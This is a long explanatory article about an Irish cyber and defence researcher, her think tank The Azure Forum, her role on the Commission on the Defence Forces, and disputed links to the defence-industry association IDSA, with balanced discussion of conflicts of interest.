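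The page lists five trustees, who are the company's legal directors: Peter Coyle (chair), Heinl, Vince McCarthy, Tonra and Pat O'Connor. The advisory council consists of Paddy McGuinness, a former UK deputy national security adviser, and Mark Mellett, a retired vice admiral who was chief of staff of the Irish Defence Forces. The fellows include academics and former officials, such as the retired Irish diplomat David Donoghue. Some had worked with Heinl before. Steve Honiss, a senior fellow, wrote two commentaries on cybercrime with her in Singapore in 2015. Alistair Cook of RSIS, her co-author on a 2014 article about human trafficking, edits *Strategic Insights* with her, according to Azure Forum's *Strategic Insights Editorial Team*.

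At first, Heinl wrote most of what the Forum published. An early version of the Forum's *Research & Analysis* lists three pieces, all originally written by her for other publishers: the deterrence article, the March 2020 commentary, and an interview with two Australian cyber diplomats for the EU blog. The Forum's list of fellows grew later.

The Forum's written funding rules are fairly strict. Staff and trustees may not accept funds that limit its research or independence, and where necessary a written agreement should give the Forum sole control over staff, topics, methods and conclusions. The trustees act as the ethics body. Since Heinl is both a trustee and the executive director, she belongs to the body that supervises her own fundraising, as happens on many small boards. The Forum names no funders on its governance page. It undertakes only to "endeavour" to report its income in future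 by broad category, such as government grants or corporate support, which would show the total from companies but not which companies gave it.

### Two studies for the Irish government

Two government departments commissioned work from Heinl in 2020. She and Sheelagh Brady, a security consultant, wrote the first study, a review of research on cybercrime for the Department of Justice and Equality. *Cybercrime* (Brady and Heinl, 2020) lists Heinl's affiliation as EXEDEC on its title page, but the department introduced her as a UCD researcher when it published the review that October. She was also running The Azure Forum by then.

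The department presented the review as timely because the pandemic had moved so much work online. In a passage on Ireland, Brady and Heinl divide cybercrime into traditional offences such as fraud and identity theft, offences that consist of illegal content, and offences that only exist because of computers, such as spreading malicious software. The second category includes incitement to terrorism, the subject of Heinl's work at the IIEA nine years earlier. The division is useful in practice because a fraud squad can investigate an online fraud largely as it would any other, whereas an attack on a computer system needs specialists who can trace it. The study was a literature review and did not measure how much cybercrime Ireland had. Heinl's profile describes it as a starting point for such research.

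The second study, for the Department of Defence, considered whether the department and the Defence Forces should have their own research, technology and innovation capability. Heinl was one of two consultants. Her profile, the only source for the study, does not give its conclusions, but it shows that the department was already paying for her advice on defence technology in the year the government appointed her to review the Defence Forces.

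### The Commission on the Defence Forces

The government set up the commission on 15 December 2020 and asked it to report within a year. Its terms of reference, reproduced in gov.ie's *Commission on the Defence Forces*, covered the size and structure of the permanent and reserve forces, the chain of command, recruitment, retention and pay structures. They listed cyber, intelligence and space alongside land, air and sea, and called for forces that could adapt to new technologies. The commission had to work from the government's existing defence policy, take account of the funding available, and keep any recommendation on pay within public sector wage policy.

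The Commission on the Defence Forces had 15 members, including the chair, Aidan O'Driscoll, a former head of the Department of Justice, according to The Irish Times' *Who is on the Commission on the Defence Forces*. The foreword to the final report thanks 16 members who served at some point, so the membership must have changed. The members included retired Irish officers and civil servants, a former Norwegian chief of defence, a senior Finnish defence official and a Danish security researcher. Heinl sat on the commission as executive director of The Azure Forum. She helped to found the IDSA in 2021, while the commission was at work.

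The Commission on the Defence Forces received about 480 submissions, and its members met more than 1,000 Defence Forces personnel, many of whom described an organisation in crisis. All three services were short of staff. The Commission also criticised a masculine culture in which people, especially women, were reluctant to complain for fear of reprisal.

Its main finding on policy was that Ireland's official defence goals were well beyond what the state paid for. To make the choice explicit, it described three Levels of Ambition (LOA):

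| Level | Aim | What it would involve | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOA 1 | Keep current capability | Replacement and routine modernisation of equipment | €1 billion, the level of spending in 2020 |
| LOA 2 | Fill the most urgent gaps | Military radar, better-protected troops, stronger intelligence, a Joint Cyber Defence Command | €1.5 billion |
| LOA 3 | Match European countries of similar size | At least 12 naval ships, a squadron of combat aircraft, a substantial mechanised force | Almost €3 billion |

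The commission said that LOA 1 would leave Ireland without a credible military defence for any sustained period. It recommended considering a move to LOA 2 in the short term while the country debated going further.

The commission used different methods to estimate the two higher costs. For LOA 2 it added up indicative figures from the Department of Defence and the Defence Forces. For LOA 3 it took the average share of national income that comparable countries spent on defence in 2020 and applied it to Ireland's national income, measured in a way that removes some of the distortion caused by multinational companies. The €3 billion is therefore what Ireland would spend at that average share, and the ships and jets could cost more or less.

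### Cyber and technology

The commission's most prominent cyber proposal was the Joint Cyber Defence Command, which would begin under LOA 2 and mature under LOA 3. The commission wanted cyber capability measured against NATO standards because Irish policy already required the Defence Forces to train and equip themselves to those standards. Ireland is not a NATO member, but its troops serve abroad with troops from member countries.

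A military cyber command could easily duplicate civilian work, so the commission said it should develop in very close coordination with the National Cyber Security Centre, the police and other agencies. The commission also argued that how much the forces could do would depend on how many trained specialists they had. Because the Defence Forces recruit nearly everyone at entry level, it proposed hiring more specialists directly, with training and fitness requirements to suit the job.

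On new technology more broadly, the commission recommended a permanent body of civilians and officers to plan future capabilities. It said this planning should include "horizon scanning", a regular search for emerging technologies that might matter later. It also said that equipment should, where possible, be usable for helping the police and civil authorities.

Some of this resembles Heinl's earlier work. In 2015 she had written about the division of labour between soldiers and civilian agencies and had recommended frequent reviews of autonomous technology. Of all the members' published work, hers was also the most clearly about cyber security. But the report was collective, and these ideas had other advocates. Hegarty, for instance, had argued for a joint force command in a 2019 article, and the commission later proposed a joint force commander. And after criminals disabled much of the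 Irish health service's computer network in May 2021, it did not take a specialist to argue for better cyber defence.

### What the government accepted

The commission published its report on 9 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That July the government chose LOA 2, with a target date of 2028, but did not commit to LOA 3. It planned to raise annual defence spending to €1.5 billion in 2022 prices.

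McEntee (2026), the defence minister, confirmed the 2028 target in a February 2026 speech to the upper house of parliament, *Seanad Statement by the Minister for Defence, Helen McEntee TD*. She added that Ireland would then move as quickly as possible to match other small Western European countries. That goal is close to the commission's definition of LOA 3, although she did not use that label or give a date.

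The budget rose from €836 million in 2022 to €1.17 billion in 2026. These figures appear to exclude military pensions, since The Irish Times put the whole defence budget at €1.1 billion in 2022. They therefore cannot be compared directly with the €1.5 billion target. Capital spending more than doubled, to €300 million.

The radar programme that the commission asked for was due to start in 2026, with counter-drone technology in the second quarter and full delivery by 2028. A national maritime security strategy, which the commission had also recommended, came out on the day of the speech. The commission had wanted a single Chief of Defence with authority over all the forces, but four years later a bill to change the high-level structures was still among the minister's priorities for future legislation.

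Staffing remained the weak point. Pay accounted for only €52 million of the €338 million budget increase, and McEntee said personnel numbers were just starting to grow again. She did not mention the Joint Cyber Defence Command, the part of the plan that depends most on finding and keeping specialists.

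## Defence industry policy and the dispute over her roles, 2021 to 2026

The government's 2022 decision to raise defence spending gave arms companies a reason to take an interest in Ireland, which had never bought much military equipment. By then Heinl had helped found an association that represents such companies. The association asks the government for several of the policies she recommends in her research, and critics dispute whether she and The Azure Forum are independent.

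### The Irish Defence and Security Association

Heinl founded IDSA in September 2021 with UCD professor Ben Tonra and former soldier Pat O'Connor, according to The Ditch's *Irish pro-militarisation group counts international arms manufacturers as members*. The Ditch is an Irish investigative news site that has published a series of critical articles about the association. O'Connor chairs IDSA and is managing director of VRAI, a military training company. The association joined the state's lobbying register under its legal name in December 2021, according to lobbying.ie's *Defence Security Industry and Research Ireland CLG* (2021). The entry lists O'Connor as the responsible person and does not mention Heinl.

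IDSA's stated mission is to help Ireland develop defence and security capabilities on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to create jobs and growth. Micheál Martin, then Tánaiste (deputy prime minister) and defence minister, defended the association in a written answer to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). He wrote that many EU countries have such associations, which help small firms find partners and subcontracts. IDSA was in regular contact with his department's research and innovation unit about EU funding.

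At first the association would not say who its members were. Mick Barry, an opposition member of parliament, complained about this in March 2024, in an exchange published as the Oireachtas' *Departmental Meetings* (2024). The Department of Defence had helped arrange a meeting between IDSA and the head of the European Defence Agency in September 2023, and Barry wanted to know who had attended. He knew only that IDSA had 15 small Irish-based firms, two research organisations and two multinationals, and that Heinl was its head of policy. Martin named O'Connor, said he had no responsibility for the association, and promised to look for more information.

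IDSA later confirmed to The Ditch that its members included the foreign arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin, Saab, KNDS and Patria. It therefore represents both large companies that may want to sell to the Irish state and small Irish firms that may want work from those companies. It has tried to bring the two groups together, according to The Ditch's *Irish lobbyists partnering with Lockheed Martin*.

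IDSA is also a client of The Azure Forum. According to the Forum's website, the association has commissioned secretariat and advisory services from the Forum since 2021. The Forum helped to set up and launch IDSA, and has since worked on its finances, board business, member recruitment and policy research. The website does not give the fee.

### What IDSA asked for

IDSA mainly asks for a defence industry strategy that includes "industrial participation". Under such a policy, a government that buys equipment abroad expects the supplier to give local firms some of the work, such as maintenance or making parts.

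The association wrote to Simon Harris, then Tánaiste and defence minister, on 3 April 2025, setting out its priorities. The Irish Examiner's *Simon Harris was lobbied by arms industry, FoI records show* reports that the association pressed him for an industry strategy and sought a quarterly meeting with Eamonn Murtagh, a senior official in his department. Heinl and O'Connor met Murtagh on 10 July. The minutes, which The Ditch obtained for *Department of Defence regularly briefing international arms lobbyists*, show that IDSA again asked for the strategy and said that small firms would benefit from knowing more about the Defence Forces' equipment plans.

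Its return for early 2026, in lobbying.ie's *Defence Security Industry and Research Ireland CLG*, lists four contacts:

| Date | Contact | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Meeting at the Department of Defence | Industrial participation, closer involvement of industry in planning, and support for small firms and research |
| 11 March | Letter to Helen McEntee, the defence minister | An invitation, with some of the priorities from the April 2025 letter |
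| 1 April | Email to Minister Burke | An invitation, with some of the same priorities |
| No date given | Email to Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies | A national stand at a London arms fair in 2027 |

Heinl and O'Connor signed the March letter inviting McEntee to open IDSA's first annual conference, according to The Ditch's *Defence officials wanted Helen McEntee to address arms lobbyist event*. Officials supported the invitation, and one wrote that a speech would let the department set its own narrative before industry began "defining expectations" about procurement. McEntee had a scheduling conflict and did not speak. The department told The Ditch that only government policy and military needs determine what the Defence Forces require.

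These requests concern general policy, and none of the register's descriptions mentions a particular weapon or contract. IDSA clearly has good access to officials, but the official's remark suggests that they were also wary of it. The register cannot show how far officials accepted IDSA's requests.

According to The Ditch, the department kept no minutes of a November 2023 meeting with IDSA. The Department of Defence has since published minutes of six meetings held between October 2024 and February 2026, a step it announced after The Ditch reported on a confidential event that IDSA had held for officials at a hotel.

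### The 2026 report on defence industry

Heinl (2026) argues at length for an industry strategy in *Designing Defence Industrial Governance in a Small EU Member State*. The Azure Forum published the report in February 2026, the same month IDSA met with the department.

She begins by noting that nobody has published a full map of the companies and research institutes that work on defence in Ireland, so the government does not know how many jobs or how much tax revenue the sector provides, or how many of the firms belong to foreign groups. She cites an estimate of about €2.3 billion for Irish defence and security exports, but figures for military equipment alone of €42.3 million in 2019 and €108.5 million in 2020. Dual-use technology probably explains most of the difference, since a chip or a software package can count as a defence-related export even if most buyers are civilian.

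The best-known figure for the sector is about 548 Irish and foreign firms active in early 2022. It comes from Dee (2022), in *Taking Stock of Ireland's Defence Industry*, a study that IDSA commissioned, Heinl edited and The Azure Forum published. The firms were concentrated in fields such as aerospace, information technology and construction, so the total probably includes many that do defence work only as a sideline. Heinl calls the study an initial overview, and it concluded that the sector still needed rigorous mapping.

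Her main argument is that Ireland has decided to modernise its armed forces without deciding what part Irish industry should play. The government's Defence Policy Review of July 2024 hardly mentions industry and sets no goals for it. The 2019 Defence Enterprise Strategy deals mostly with innovation. Since Ireland has no policy on industrial participation, it could buy a radar system abroad and depend on the manufacturer for every repair.

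Heinl argues that the effect of higher defence spending on the Irish economy depends on how much of the equipment is imported, and she wants the government to find out. She is sceptical of official optimism about EU programmes. Ireland is contributing about €150 million to the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027, but Irish participants received only €11.6 million from it in 2021 and 2022, most of which went to universities. The receipts cover only two of the seven years, so the figures do not show a final loss. One obstacle to Irish participation is that Ireland has no system for giving companies' staff and premises the security clearance that defence projects require.

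Besides the map, the strategy and the participation policy, she recommends:

- a central catalogue of the defence products that Irish firms develop, going beyond one that IDSA compiled in 2025
- dedicated funding for defence research and industry
- an active government effort to interest civilian technology firms in defence work
- a clear division of responsibilities among departments and state agencies
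- a public explanation of how a defence industry fits with military neutrality

Heinl thinks small firms with advanced civilian technology are Ireland's best prospect. She points out that Austria is neutral and has a mature arms industry. But she leaves open whether EU defence plans, which are meant partly to help the 23 member states that belong to NATO, could draw Ireland into alignment with the alliance in practice.

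The report is less convincing on how much Ireland should spend and how fast. Heinl treats NATO's new target of 5% of GDP as the norm across the EU, although Ireland is not a member of NATO and the allies have until 2035 to reach it. She gives Irish defence spending as 0.24% of GDP in 2024, the lowest share in the EU, but the defence commission had avoided GDP in its own comparison because multinational companies distort Ireland's figure. She wants Ireland to move faster towards the readiness the EU seeks by 2030, and suggests the state could act as it did in the pandemic. Military sources told The Irish Times that the Defence Forces cannot absorb so much change at once. Heinl asks whether this view is out of date, but says little about where the extra soldiers and specialists would come from.

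Judging by their titles, two essays for The Azure Forum have similar themes. One, from December 2025, is about whether Ireland is so exceptional that it need not prepare for an existential threat to Europe. The other, from March 2026, is about why the country has no modern system for governing its defence industry.

### Changes in government policy

By the time the report appeared, the government had moved some way towards what Heinl and IDSA wanted. The Department of Defence had set up a unit to deal with industry and EU programmes, and its strategy for 2025 to 2028 assigns the unit to work with small Irish firms. In September 2025 a government plan on competitiveness prioritised the growth of commercial dual-use businesses. In January 2026 Timmy Dooley, speaking in the upper house for the defence minister, said that requirements for local maintenance, training or supply could strengthen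 the country's defence. He said work on this was continuing, so it was not yet a firm policy.

Cyber Ireland, an industry group, held a briefing with IDSA in March 2026. Its account of the briefing, *Cybersecurity for the Defence Sector* (2026), reports a capital budget for defence of €1.7 billion for 2026 to 2030, 55% more than the previous baseline. It also says that the state has formally established the Joint Cyber Defence Command, which the defence commission had proposed. The command is to grow to 300 people and be able to carry out offensive as well as defensive operations.

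The law was changing more slowly. IDSA acknowledged in its email about the London arms fair that legislative changes were still to come, and in February 2026 the security clearance system was not yet in place.

### The parliamentary hearing of May 2023

Most of the criticism of Heinl concerns public appearances she made under The Azure Forum's name alone. On 16 May 2023 she addressed the parliamentary committee on foreign affairs and defence. The committee's notice (Oireachtas, 2023) lists her posts at The Azure Forum and UCD but not her role in IDSA.

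Her subject was hybrid threats, which combine open and covert methods, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and economic pressure, to pursue an undeclared aim. In her statement, published by the Oireachtas (2023), she argued that Irish discussion of disinformation had paid too little attention to foreign states that use it as a strategic tool. She noted that the defence commission had found no overall national strategy against hybrid threats. She thought Ireland was already taking many useful measures but needed a common framework to coordinate them. She also recommended regular threat assessments, probably supported by stronger intelligence services, and cited Finland as a model.

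Heinl briefly mentioned AI as a tool that could change the content, speed and volume of information reaching the public and politicians. Another witness, Eileen Culloty of Dublin City University, gave the warning of an AI "arms race" that made the headline of *Oireachtas committee warned of 'arms race' with AI technologies* (Sherlock, 2023).

She did not ask for weapons here, so her IDSA role was less relevant than it would have been at a procurement hearing. She did ask for support for independent research organisations outside government. The Azure Forum describes itself as one and would presumably have been eligible.

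### The government forum of June 2023

The following month the government held a four-day public forum on international security policy in Cork, Galway and Dublin. Critics, including President Michael D. Higgins, suspected it was meant to weaken support for neutrality. On the first day Heinl spoke on a panel about cyber security and then moderated a session on maritime security and critical infrastructure. Gov.ie's *Consultative Forum Programme* describes her in both entries only as executive director of The Azure Forum.

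The Ditch covered this omission in *Arms lobbyists told clients to take part 'to fullest extent' in government neutrality forum* and reported that the speakers' biographies also left out her role in IDSA. According to internal messages it had seen, IDSA had urged its members a month before the event to attend, watch online or send submissions. The organisers had given IDSA five places in Galway and one each in Cork and Dublin. Heinl and IDSA declined to comment.

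The programme confirms part of this account. The Ditch also reports that the biography of another speaker, Carlo Webster, described his research institute as a founding member of IDSA, so the organisers evidently did not exclude such information. The Ditch does not say whether Heinl or the organisers wrote her entry.

The omission matters because the maritime session was about what the state should do to protect undersea cables and energy installations. Speakers suggested drones, satellites and more investment in the navy, all of which would require suppliers. A moderator chooses the questions, and the audience could have judged hers better if it had known she was a director of an industry association.

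Her remarks do not read like lobbying, though. The fullest account of them is *Freedom to Choose?* (2023), by the peace group Swords to Ploughshares, an opponent of the forum. The group complains that she appeared twice while other groups had no place, and that she opened the maritime session with "the threat landscape" instead of asking where the threats came from. But it also reports that on the cyber panel she called for more regulation of dual-use exports and of investors in strategic infrastructure, which exporters rarely ask for. When another panellist raised the ethics of AI-enabled weapons, she spoke about their effects on diplomacy and the need to rethink the rules for peace and war, much as she had in her earlier research.

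### Whether The Azure Forum is independent

The Phoenix, an Irish current-affairs magazine, more broadly questions the description of The Azure Forum as an "independent security think tank", citing its reports for IDSA, its links with the western defence industry and a series of discussions on the European Defence Fund that Heinl and Tonra organised in 2020. The Ditch adds that IDSA, in its internal strategy documents, treats The Azure Forum as integral to the association's plans. According to records The Ditch obtained, the Forum arranged meetings for IDSA with the Department of Defence and put IDSA in touch with NATO's industry advisory groups.

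The Forum has disclosed that it works for IDSA. In February 2022, well before the government forum, its web page for Dee's study stated that IDSA had commissioned the work. The page described the report as independent but did not mention that Heinl had co-founded IDSA. Her 2026 report discloses more. An endnote to her name on the title page states that she is a co-founding director of IDSA, that The Azure Forum provides it with policy and executive support, and that she has been an acting IDSA executive since July 2024.

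The same report carries the Forum's standard notice that it takes no institutional positions and that opinions belong to the authors. The rule is reasonable for a think tank whose fellows disagree, but it does not address the objection about who pays for and supervises the work. All three of IDSA's founders are among The Azure Forum's five trustees, although Tonra joined the board only around 2024, according to The Phoenix. The trustees are also the Forum's ethics body, so most of the people who would judge a question about its work for IDSA have an interest in the association.

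The overlap also affects the evidence in the 2026 report. Heinl writes that bodies such as IDSA have recommended a defence industry strategy, and cites an IDSA policy brief from September 2024. She wrote that brief herself, so it gives her argument no independent support. The endnote discloses her position, but a reader has to compare the references to notice that she wrote the brief.

Some of what The Azure Forum publishes cannot fairly be called industry advocacy. In 2022, for instance, its research covered drug smuggling, human trafficking and corruption among port and airport workers, according to its *Latest News*. The objection is strongest for its work on defence procurement and industry, where its client wants particular policies.

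### The paid study and the defence commission

The Phoenix also points to the timing of Heinl's appointment to the Commission on the Defence Forces. In 2020 she was an associate partner at Vedette, the consultancy that worked with the Department of Defence on the study of a research and technology capability. The magazine reports that Vedette received €30,012 and that Heinl joined the commission three months after the study came out. The commission then recommended a large increase in defence spending.

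The dates are right, since the study appeared in September 2020 and the government set up the commission that December, before IDSA existed. But the fee went to the firm, and The Phoenix does not say how much of it Heinl received. Governments often appoint people who have already advised them, and a specialist in cyber security and defence technology was an obvious choice.

A more serious difficulty arose in the commission's last five months, from September 2021 to February 2022. Heinl was helping to decide its recommendations on military spending while she was a founder of IDSA, an association whose members could gain from that spending. She also edited the industry study that IDSA commissioned, which The Azure Forum published in the same month as the commission's report. The Phoenix does not say whether she declared the new role to her colleagues. She was one of 15 members, and there is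 no sign that she steered the result towards IDSA's interests. A published declaration would have helped to settle the matter.
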